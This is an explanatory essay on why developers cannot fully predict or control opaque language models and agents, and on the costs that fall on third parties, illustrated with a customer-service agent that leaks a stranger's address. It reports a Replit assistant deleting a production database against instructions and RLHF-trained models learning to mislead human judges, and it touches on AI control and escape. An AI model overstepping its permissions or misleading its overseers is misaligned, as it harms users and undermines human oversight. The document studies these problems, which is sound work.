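# The limits of predicting and controlling opaque AI models, and the harm these limits cause to third parties

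## What does it mean to predict or control an AI model?

General-purpose AI models are computer programs that can do many kinds of task, from translating a contract to writing software. Most are large language models, which learned to produce text from an enormous amount of it. Developers set up a training process that produces the model's rules, instead of writing the rules themselves, and then find out how the model behaves largely by trying it. So nobody, including the developer, can fully predict what a model will produce in a given case or guarantee that it will behave as intended.

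The consequences can reach *third parties*, which are people or organisations that a model affects but that did not develop, deploy or use it. Economists call a cost an *externality*, or spillover, when it falls on third parties and whoever caused it does not pay.

Suppose a furniture company connects a language model to its customer-service inbox. The system reads each message, looks up the order, and writes and sends a reply. It can also issue refunds. When a customer asks about a late delivery, the system looks up the wrong order, and its reply includes the home address of a stranger, a woman whose brother had bought her a chair. She is a third party because she never wrote to the company, and she has probably never heard of the model. If she loses time, money or sleep because of the leak and the company doesn't compensate her, her loss is an externality. Whether anyone could have foreseen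 or prevented the mistake depends on what we mean by "foresee" and "prevent", and defining those words requires a rough understanding of how the system works.

### How developers build and run a language model

A language model is a very long list of numbers, its *parameters* or weights, together with a fixed recipe for doing arithmetic with them. Text goes in as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Out comes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, namely the probability that it comes next. After "Thank you for your", the model in the furniture company's inbox might give 0.55 to "message", 0.30 to "order", 0.05 to "patience" and tiny amounts to many thousands of others (invented figures). The software picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. A reply of 200 tokens takes 200 rounds. If x is the customer's message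 and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of exactly that reply is a product:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The parameters begin as more or less random numbers. In *pre-training*, developers feed the model passages of text, and an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 0.02 gives an error of 3.9, and a probability of 0.2 gives 1.6. The algorithm then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the scale at billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Programmers never enter a definition of "refund" or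 "private address", so whatever in the model corresponds to these ideas results from the small shifts.

The resulting model continues text well but is not yet much use for handling email. In *post-training*, developers train the model further on chosen examples and reward outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as a test of whether a sum is correct. This stage shapes the model's manner, its refusals and a growing share of its skills. During this stage, many recent models also learn to write a *chain of thought*, or intermediate reasoning, before the answer.

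An *agent* is a model with tools, which let it take actions as well as produce text. Ordinary software connects the model to the tools. When the model writes "look up order 4471" in the agreed format, the software performs the lookup and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The furniture company's agent is therefore the same next-token model, run in a loop. A wrong token may only make a letter clumsier, but in an order number it can bring up another customer's address.

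### Unknown workings and secret workings

People call AI models "opaque" or "black boxes" for two different reasons. One is that nobody understands how the models work. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, because a model spreads its information over billions of parameters and no single part is plainly responsible for a given behaviour. The developer of the furniture company's model could print every number the model computed while it wrote the fatal reply and still not know why the model wrote it.

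The other reason is secrecy. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems they found and how the model did in their own tests, but they keep much of this to themselves, partly to protect trade secrets and security. Jenna Burrell's article *How the machine thinks*, which covers spam filters, credit scoring and similar systems, attributes opacity to secrecy, to technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code, and to machine learning itself.

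The two problems need very different remedies. A legislature could end much of the secrecy by requiring disclosure, but it cannot make a developer disclose an explanation that the developer does not have. The term *opaque model* is best reserved for this harder case, in which developers cannot reliably trace how an input leads to an output. The woman with the chair faces both problems, since she cannot learn from the developer why the agent made the mistake or whether the developer had seen such mistakes before.

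### What there is to predict

The narrowest thing to predict is a single output. Predicting the exact words of the next reply is hard because of random sampling alone, and few people need to do it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that proposes the subject as a research field, notes that original output is one reason people use such models. It is more useful to predict whether the reply will be correct and harmless. The paper proposes building a second model, a predictor, that estimates this from features of the request before the first model runs. It illustrates the idea with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. For one system, whether a trip goes well depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and for another it depends almost entirely on fog. For two others, any pattern in the good and bad trips is so complex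 that only a complicated formula could capture it.

A company may care more about how often a model fails than about any single reply, for instance how many replies in ten thousand disclose a stranger's address. This rate can be predictable even when individual failures are not. If each reply independently has a one in ten chance of being bad, then about 1,000 of 10,000 replies will be bad, give or take a few dozen, but nobody can predict which ones.

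An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this consistency by running each task several times, taking the share of successes p, computing (2p − 1)² and averaging over tasks. An agent that always fails on the tenth of messages that concern returns from abroad, and never fails elsewhere, has a p of 0 or 1 on every task and scores 1. An agent that fails at random on a tenth of its attempts at every message has p = 0.9 throughout and scores 0.64. Both answer 90% of the mail correctly. The company can avoid the first agent's failures by sending returns from abroad to a member of staff, but it has no such rule for the second.

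Rabanser and colleagues applied a set of such measures to 15 models on two benchmarks (standard test sets) and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. This suggests that a more capable model is not necessarily much more reliable, though the study used only two benchmarks and did not cover deliberate attacks.

Developers also try to predict the skills of the next model. They can use computing power, data and number of parameters to estimate a planned model's average score, but they cannot always tell which behaviours will appear in it. The furniture company faces this problem whenever the developer replaces the model behind its inbox, because what the company learned about the old model may not hold for the new one.

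The broadest target is the effect in the world, which includes how many addresses leak, who receives them, what those people do, and whether customers stop writing. The model is only one cause of these effects, and tests before release predict them poorly. Even a perfect forecast of the agent's error rate would not be enough to predict how much harm the errors do, because a leaked address may go unread or may reach a violent former husband.

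### What counts as control

Researchers treat control as a separate task from prediction. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, covers risk assessment in one chapter and building trustworthy systems in another. In the furniture company's case, control could mean any of the following.

The developer can shape the model's behaviour in training by rewarding replies that keep personal data private. This can make a disclosure less likely but not impossible, and the rewards capture only part of what the developer wants.

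The company can limit what the system is able to do. For example, the surrounding software could give the agent only those orders that came from the sender's own e-mail address. The agent would then not receive the woman's record, so it could not copy her address from it, whatever tokens the model produced. This limit would also make the agent less useful, because it could no longer help a brother who writes from his work account.

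Finally, people can correct or stop the system. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines control as people being able, at every moment, to halt a system, overrule its decisions and correct its behaviour. A clerk might approve replies before they go out, or the software might halt the agent after a certain number of complaints. How well this works depends largely on whether an action can be undone. The company can reverse a mistaken refund, but it cannot take back an address that the agent has emailed to a stranger.

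An instruction is more text for an AI model to process, and it shifts the probabilities of the model's actions much as training does, whereas a limit makes an action impossible. Rabanser and colleagues describe how an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database although it had been instructed not to. Withholding the assistant's permission to delete the database would have been a limit.

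*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* quotes with approval the view that predictability is a prerequisite for effective human control. This seems right for the clerk, because someone who cannot tell which replies are risky must either read them all or approve them unread. It is less convincing for permissions, because a company deciding to withhold an order record has to foresee the kind of harm but not any particular output. Prediction also does not guarantee control, since a company may know its agent's failure rate quite precisely and have no means of lowering it.

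### The *International AI Safety Report* and its standing

Bengio and colleagues write that developers "cannot fully predict or control what behaviours a model will exhibit". The sentence appears in a box on the causes of *misalignment*, a model's tendency to behave in ways that its developers or users did not intend. In their chapter on reliability, they write more specifically that developers often cannot explain a model's behaviour in any meaningful way, anticipate particular failures or show that such failures will not occur.

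The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the work, and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers. The British government commissioned it, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, and over 100 experts contributed. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to senior advisers, to reviewers from civil society and industry, and to a panel with nominees from 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. The United States is not among the listed countries. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the companies whose limits the sentence describes could have objected to it.

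The statement is therefore a careful summary of what specialists accept, and it gives no figure for how far prediction or control falls short. The word "fully" matters because, in the same chapter on reliability, Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems had generally become more reliable over the preceding year. On evidence published before December 2025, they judged that AI systems still lacked the capabilities to escape human control, and they recorded wide disagreement among experts about whether this could ever happen. They make no policy recommendations, and according to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor or government.

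### AI as "normal technology"

Sayash Kapoor, a member of the writing group, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, are also the best-known advocates of a more confident view. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and argues that this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

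Narayanan and Kapoor argue that debates about control focus too much on two extremes: training the model to be safe by itself, and having a human approve every action. Engineers in other fields already use many methods that fall between the two. Auditors can examine a system before release and at intervals afterwards. Circuit breakers can halt it when some measure passes a threshold. The security principle of "least privilege" limits its access to what its task requires, and designers can make its actions reversible. None of these methods requires anyone to understand the model's parameters. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect businesses to want them, because a badly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth running. Their example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo prospered while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, which had worse safety records, failed. This example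 covers only a few companies in an industry where crashes make the news and regulators can revoke licences, so it may not apply to AI that handles office email.

"AI as Normal Technology" does not assume that opaque models are easy to predict. It cites a sepsis prediction tool from the health-software company Epic, which did well in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The paper argues that such failures are a reason these systems spread slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and that this slowness is a protection. Its argument excludes military AI and assumes that AI will not become much more capable than people working with AI's help.

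The journalist Derek Thompson has argued that AI's risks are emergent and unknown even to its developers, and that this sets AI apart from earlier technologies and justifies extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan reply, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that society should invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it wherever it arises. This is a fair answer to unpredictability, since better-defended hospitals and power grids are also safer against attacks that nobody foresaw. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have so far done little to build resilience.

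This view is consistent with the sentence about prediction and control. One can accept that no developer knows what the furniture company's agent will write next and still hold that a sensible order database would have kept the woman's address safe. But the company needs a reason to build that database properly. Business sense provides one only where the company bears the cost of its errors, and the company loses little from a leaked address if the victim is not a customer. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this difficulty. They write that industries have raced to the bottom on safety when companies could push the costs onto others, and that the races ended once regulation made the companies pay.

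## Why can developers not say in advance what a model will output?

A developer can run a model to see how it replies to a particular message, but that test does not reliably predict later replies. A second run may give a different reply, a customer may word the same request differently, and the developer cannot test messages that customers have not yet sent. Engineers can remove some of these obstacles, though doing so has drawbacks, and can only reduce others. All of them affect even a model whose parameters never change, so they are separate from the unexpected behavior that training can produce.

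### Random sampling

A setting called *temperature* adjusts the probabilities from which the software draws each token. At temperature T, the software raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose the furniture company's agent has written "Your chair will arrive on" and that only three tokens can follow (invented figures).

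| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Tuesday | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Friday | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 |

For the middle column, the software squares 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and divides each square by their sum, 0.46. At temperature zero, it takes the most probable token.

Even mild randomness in choosing each token makes the exact text of a whole reply unpredictable. If the most likely token had a probability of 0.9 at each of 200 steps and one other token had the remaining 0.1, the chance of drawing the most likely token every time would be 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise the most likely token's probability to about 0.988, and the chance of drawing it 200 times in a row to about 9%.

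Engineers can turn off random sampling by setting the temperature to zero, though this makes the outputs somewhat less varied. But a repeatable answer may still be wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Without random sampling, it would probably have given the same date every time, but there would have been no better reason to believe it.

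### Rounding differences between runs

On most commercial servers, a model can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature zero, the setting that should make it perfectly repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces the problem to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, a computer calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but it calculates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

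A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects how the chips divide up long sums. The model can therefore compute slightly different token probabilities for the same message at a busy hour than at a quiet one. This usually doesn't change the reply, but when two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely, the difference can determine which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply then follows from that token.

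Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so the difference was harmless here.

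The company then rewrote the addition routines to always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. With the new routines, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the new routines, which the company had not yet fully optimised, increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, added the same approach to their software.

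So this cause can be removed too, but only by whoever runs the server. The fix also doesn't guarantee the same answer on different equipment. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the chips can change a model's responses. The effect is worse in models that write a long chain of thought, because a small rounding difference near the beginning can change all the reasoning that follows.

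### Wording and format

A model that always gives the same output for the same input can still answer differently when the input is reworded. Two differently worded messages are different sequences of tokens even if they mean the same thing to a person, and nothing in the model's arithmetic guarantees that it will answer them alike.

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the content of test questions the same and changed only layout details such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation after a label. The accuracy of one model of the time, LLaMA-2-13B, could differ by as much as 76 percentage points between two layouts of the same task.

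Later work suggests that figures of this kind overstate the problem for newer models. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tried twelve prompt templates on seven models and six benchmarks. Much of the apparent sensitivity came from the scoring, because the usual automatic graders rejected correct answers phrased in unexpected ways. When a language model judged the answers by their meaning, the scores varied much less across templates.

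This is more reassuring about average scores than about single replies, since a model could score 90% with each of two templates but get a different tenth of the questions wrong each time. Developers can reduce the sensitivity by training on many phrasings of the same request. The furniture company can also keep the wording of its own instructions constant and test again whenever it changes them, but it can't control how its customers write.

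Some messages will also differ in substance from anything in the model's training or testing data, which researchers call *distribution shift*. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. This question may be rare in training text, and some models may get it wrong.

### The number of possible inputs

If wording matters, a developer might try to test every wording. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens is

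100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. If there were a computer for every atom, and each had tested a billion billion prompts a second since the Big Bang, together they would have tested fewer than 10¹¹⁶ of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts. Too many prompts would remain to test even without the gibberish, which makes up nearly all of them. If only two tokens made sense at each position, there would still be about 10³⁰¹ prompts.

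Developers cannot say in advance what an opaque model will output because nobody can state a rule for its behaviour that is both complete and simple enough to reason with. Programmers can predict what a program that adds two 20-digit numbers will do because they know the rule it follows, even though it has about 10⁴⁰ possible inputs and only a tiny fraction have ever been tried. Without such a rule, testers of an opaque model have to generalise from a sample, which works reasonably well for common failures and badly for rare ones.

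A company can avoid this problem by accepting fewer kinds of input. If the furniture company replaced its inbox with a form where customers choose one of five reasons for writing, it could test the agent on all five. But it would lose most of what made a language model attractive.

### Errors over many steps

An agent's task may take dozens or hundreds of steps, each of which can fail. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99, and errors are independent, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the probability per step is 0.999, that chance rises to about 90%.

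Real errors are often not independent. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes on 98 of every 100 tasks and gets half the steps wrong on the other two. Its average success rate per step is still 99%, but it now completes 98% of its tasks. An average over all steps is therefore a poor guide to performance on long tasks unless one also knows whether the errors cluster.

One mistake can also cause others. If an agent opens the wrong order at step three, it may carry out every later step correctly but for the wrong customer. This makes the consequences worse when a task goes wrong, but doesn't change how often that happens.

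An agent that noticed and repaired nine out of ten of its errors would reduce a 1% error rate per step to an effective 0.1%. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems still had difficulty recovering from basic errors in longer workflows at the beginning of 2026. They also report that, within a year, the coding tasks agents could reliably complete had grown from ones that take a human programmer under ten minutes to ones that take about half an hour. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the time, agents must have become about a third as likely to make a fatal error at each step.

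Nobody can stop errors from compounding across an agent's steps, because the probabilities of getting each step right multiply. But engineers can reduce the number of steps the agent takes without a check, for instance by having the furniture company's software confirm that the order number belongs to the sender before the agent continues.

### Rice's theorem

People sometimes argue that mathematics rules out predicting AI altogether, and they usually cite Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of a program's behavior, such as whether it ever prints a private address. It holds that no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

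No checker can decide, for every program, whether that program ever prints a private address. If such a checker existed, it could also decide whether any program M eventually finishes. A developer could write a new program that runs M, discards M's output, and then prints a private address. The new program would print the address exactly when M finishes, so checking it would reveal whether M finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide whether a program finishes for all programs.

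The theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but a checker for one particular program may still be possible. A language model with fixed parameters accepts inputs up to a maximum length, and the company can cap the length of its replies. Every run then ends after a known number of steps, and the number of possible inputs is finite. A checker could in principle go through all of them, but 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs are far too many to check in practice.

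A proof can sometimes avoid that obstacle, as it does for the program that adds two numbers. Researchers have proved properties of small neural networks for whole ranges of inputs, but no one has done anything comparable for the general behaviour of a large language model. An agent that could run for ever and store unlimited notes would be closer to the programs in Rice's theorem, but limiting its steps and storage makes it finite again.

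For a model that samples at random, the company needs to know how likely the model is to print a given address, rather than whether it can. At any temperature above zero, every token has some probability, however small, unless the software cuts off the unlikely ones, so the model could print almost any address.

### Why some false answers follow from training

Kalai and colleagues make a more limited claim, but a more informative one because it concerns a rate. They argue that ordinary training produces a certain minimum rate of *hallucinations*, meaning plausible falsehoods. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI and the fourth at Georgia Tech.

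They begin by comparing two tasks: producing true statements and telling true statements from false ones. Any language model can serve as a judge of truth if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues test this judge on a mixture of half true statements and half randomly chosen false ones, and prove that

error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the judge − V/E − δ

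V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of plausible false ones. For one person's birthday, the valid statements are the right date and "I don't know", and the false ones are the 364 wrong dates, so V/E is only 2/364. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It compares the share of the training text made up of statements the model rates above the threshold with their share of the model's own output, and is zero when the two match.

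A model may give wrong answers for several reasons, and better engineering can remove some of them. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three each time, partly because it receives the word in chunks instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out in its chain of thought, reliably gives the correct answer, one.

Birthdays are harder, because they follow no pattern. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help a person or a model work out the next person's. To estimate how many birthdays the training text leaves out, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Turing. If a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she saw only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a species she hasn't seen is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model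 fresh from pre-training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The full theorem subtracts some corrections. With probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of facts that appear once, N is the number of training examples and E is now the number of wrong answers to each question. For s = 0.20, E = 364 and 100 million examples, the corrections other than δ come to about 0.02, which leaves a minimum of 18%.

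The model could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know". But pre-training rewards it for imitating text, and people who write about someone's birthday usually state the date. A model that refused whenever it was unsure would imitate this text badly, so its δ would be large. Kalai and colleagues show that δ should be small after standard pre-training, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would reduce the training error.

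"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes hallucination as inevitable only for *base models*, meaning models that have only been pre-trained. A program that answered what it could from a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

Post-training could in principle teach models to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it has not fully done so because of how tests are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

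One proposal is to tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer. With a confidence threshold of 90%, for example, a correct answer would earn one point, a wrong one would lose nine and "I don't know" would score zero. A model that was 80% sure would expect to score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 by answering, so it would do better to say "I don't know".

The first half of this argument is a proof that depends on its assumptions. One is that the training data contain no errors. Real data contain errors, but Kalai and colleagues expect these to raise the model's error rate, so the minimum should still hold. The assumption that facts are arbitrary limits the result more. It holds for birthdays and street addresses, but not for facts that a model can work out from other things it has learned.

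What counts as a fact also matters. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defines truth only by the source text. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 version adds prompts and the answer "I don't know", and directly separates valid statements from errors.

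The evidence for the second half of the explanation, about scoring, is a survey of benchmarks and a simple proof that guessing is the best strategy under such rules. This evidence makes the explanation plausible, but it doesn't show how far hallucinations would fall if the scoring changed.

If the furniture company's agent has to state a customer's address without seeing the customer's record, it is likely to make up a plausible one, much as a model might with a birthday. A search tool helps, but Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that has learned to guess may still do so when the search finds nothing.

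### Predicting success instead of words

None of these obstacles prevents anyone from estimating whether a reply will be good. The research programme called Predictable AI, with its second model that forecasts where the first will succeed, is built on this distinction. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines the unpredictability of a system as the average error of the best predictor that one can build from a given family of methods on a given budget. In a simplified form,

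unpredictability = min over predictors p̂ of the average of S(p̂, v)

where v is what actually happened, for instance 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one, and S is a penalty for forecasts that miss. On this definition unpredictability depends partly on the forecaster. A failure that looks random to one team may follow a pattern that another team finds with more data.

Even a perfect forecaster can have some error. If chance alone determines whether a reply is correct, with probability 0.7, the best forecast is 0.7 and its average squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Predictability also isn't enough to make a system good, since a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. The paper therefore proposes looking for a *validity envelope*, the range of conditions in which a system is predictably good enough, and rejecting requests outside it.

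To find such a range, a forecaster needs to know what makes a request difficult for a model. People are poor at judging this by intuition. Bengio and colleagues note that leading systems answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in a picture. An average test score does not help predict success on individual questions either, because it gives every question the same chance.

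*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) rates each question by what it demands. Its method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), uses 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 and above, covering demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and how unusual the question is. The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and its ratings on a sample agreed well with those of five people. One of the scales measures the volume of work. The preprint of the same title (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) explains this scale with the example of ten simple additions that count as correct only if all ten are right. Each addition is as easy as it would be alone, but a mistake somewhere in the set is more likely.

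Each model gets a profile on the same scales. Its ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. One fairly small reasoning model, for example, has abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 in three kinds of reasoning. Its scores differ widely on two tests that supposedly both measure mathematical reasoning. It answers 90.5% of GSM8K, a school-level test, correctly, and a typical question there demands 2 or less on these scales. It scores 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, which has demands of around 4 and 5.

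Zhou and colleagues then trained a predictor for each of 15 models, using only the 18 demand ratings and a measure of how easy the answer was to guess. They report each predictor's performance as an AUROC, which is the chance that it rated success as more likely on a random question the model got right than on a random question the model got wrong. A coin toss would score 0.5, and so would forecasting the model's average accuracy for every question.

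| Questions to predict | AUROC of the ADeLe predictor |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Tasks absent from the predictor's training | 0.81 |
| Whole benchmarks absent from its training | 0.75 |

The predicted probabilities were also close to actual success rates, with an average gap of about 2 percentage points on unseen tasks and 4 on unseen benchmarks. Another predictor, a language model trained on the text of the questions, did as well on familiar tasks, but its score fell to 0.79 on unseen tasks and dropped further on unseen benchmarks.

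These results show that success is partly predictable even on unfamiliar tasks, but with an AUROC of 0.81, people would still have a lot to check. Suppose the furniture company used such a predictor to decide which replies a clerk should check, and the risk scores of good and bad replies formed two overlapping bell curves of equal width. To catch nine out of ten bad replies, the clerk would also have to read about half of the good ones. With an AUROC of 0.75, which may be more realistic for customers' letters, the clerk would have to read more than 60% of the good ones.

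The study also leaves out much of what the company needs to know. The strongest model it tested was OpenAI's o1, which newer systems have overtaken. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their collection has very few good questions at the highest levels of demand. They graded answers to test questions, and write that tasks for agents may require more advanced grading. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends the approach from what models can do to what they tend to do, and uses the same demand ratings to estimate risk before a model answers. But a correct answer about a late delivery can still contain a stranger's address. To predict such leaks, the company would need past replies in which someone had marked them.

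## Why does training not settle how a model behaves?

Training is the strongest influence developers have on a model. They can forecast the model's average error on ordinary text quite well, but particular skills are harder to forecast. Behavior is harder still, because training rewards outputs on a limited set of examples, and many different rules could produce the same outputs. Developers often discover which rule a model has learned only when it receives an unfamiliar kind of input.

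### Forecasting the average error

Before spending months on a large model, developers train a series of small ones and fit a *scaling law*, a formula that relates a model's error to its size and its amount of training data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form as

L(p, d) = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

L is the error measure described earlier (a negative logarithm), averaged over many tokens, p is the number of parameters, and d is the number of training tokens. The constant ε is the error that would remain with unlimited model size and data, since nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. Developers estimate ε and the other four constants from the small models.

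Suppose that ε is 1.70, the size term is 0.08, the data term is 0.16, and both exponents are 0.3 (invented figures). The expected error is then 1.94. Doubling both the parameters and the data multiplies the size and data terms by 2^(−0.3), or 0.81, and the error falls to about 1.89. The typical probability that the model assigns to the right token rises from about 14.4% to about 15%. This forecast helps someone decide whether to buy more chips, but it doesn't show whether the new model will match a customer's message to the right order.

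Even the average error takes work to forecast. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted their law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with 268 million. They could not see a law when they tried only four combinations of training settings at each size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Small mistakes in the law's constants also cause larger errors when the forecast is for a much larger model. If the true exponent is 0.30 and a developer estimates 0.28, the size term will be wrong by about 1% when model size doubles, but by about 15% when it increases a thousandfold.

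A model's average performance probably improves smoothly because it combines gains over billions of tokens in skills that improve at different rates, such as spelling, geography and Python. A test of one skill doesn't average across skills in this way.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored close to chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability *emergent* if it was absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. This raised a safety concern because a dangerous skill might appear in the same way.

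In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose the answer to a sum is ten tokens long, and a test gives a point only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, the expected score is the chance of getting each token right, raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a fully correct answer |
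|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 98% | 82% |

The left column could rise steadily as models grow while the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. A test that gave credit for each token would have shown the improvement all along.

This explains many of the jumps but offers limited reassurance. The furniture company's customer needs the whole order number, because nine correct digits out of ten may bring up somebody else's order. A smoother measure helps a forecaster only if she already knows which skill to measure and how the measure relates to what people care about.

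Researchers first asked whether jumps were real, and later counted how often forecasts worked. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) describes research in which average scores over many benchmarks were predictable but scores on single tasks remained noisy. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that, as the error fell, performance followed the expected curve on 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped, varied wildly or showed no trend.

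Results on the same task could also differ between laboratories. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study and followed a clean curve in another, although both used some of the same training data. Lourie, Hu and Cho used models trained by other researchers, and they acknowledge that better methods may make more tasks predictable. The 39% therefore applies to one set of tasks under current practice, and the figure could differ for other tasks or methods.

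By 2026 researchers had settled part of the argument by finding that better measures remove some irregularities but not others. Lourie, Cho and colleagues also build on an encouraging 2025 result that models trained on the same data tend to have the same skills when they have the same error, whatever their size or design. A developer can thus expect two such models to have similar skills without knowing what those skills will be.

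The formula covers only pre-training. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in capability increasingly come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Developers also use post-training to try to determine what a model does with its skills.

### Rewarding the wrong thing

A developer who wants correct answers can reward correctness directly only if she can check it. Otherwise she rewards something she can measure, such as the approval of a human judge, and hopes that correct answers score highest. Researchers call it *goal misspecification* when the reward instead favours something the developer did not want.

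*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* describes a 2024 experiment on this by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard post-training method that makes outputs more likely if people approve of them or would be expected to. The team applied it to models that answered questions about long texts or wrote programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each output was correct.

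After the training, people judged more of the outputs to be correct, but the models had not become better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. Nobody set out to reward the models for misleading people, but a persuasive wrong answer earned the same reward as a right one whenever the judge ran out of time to check it.

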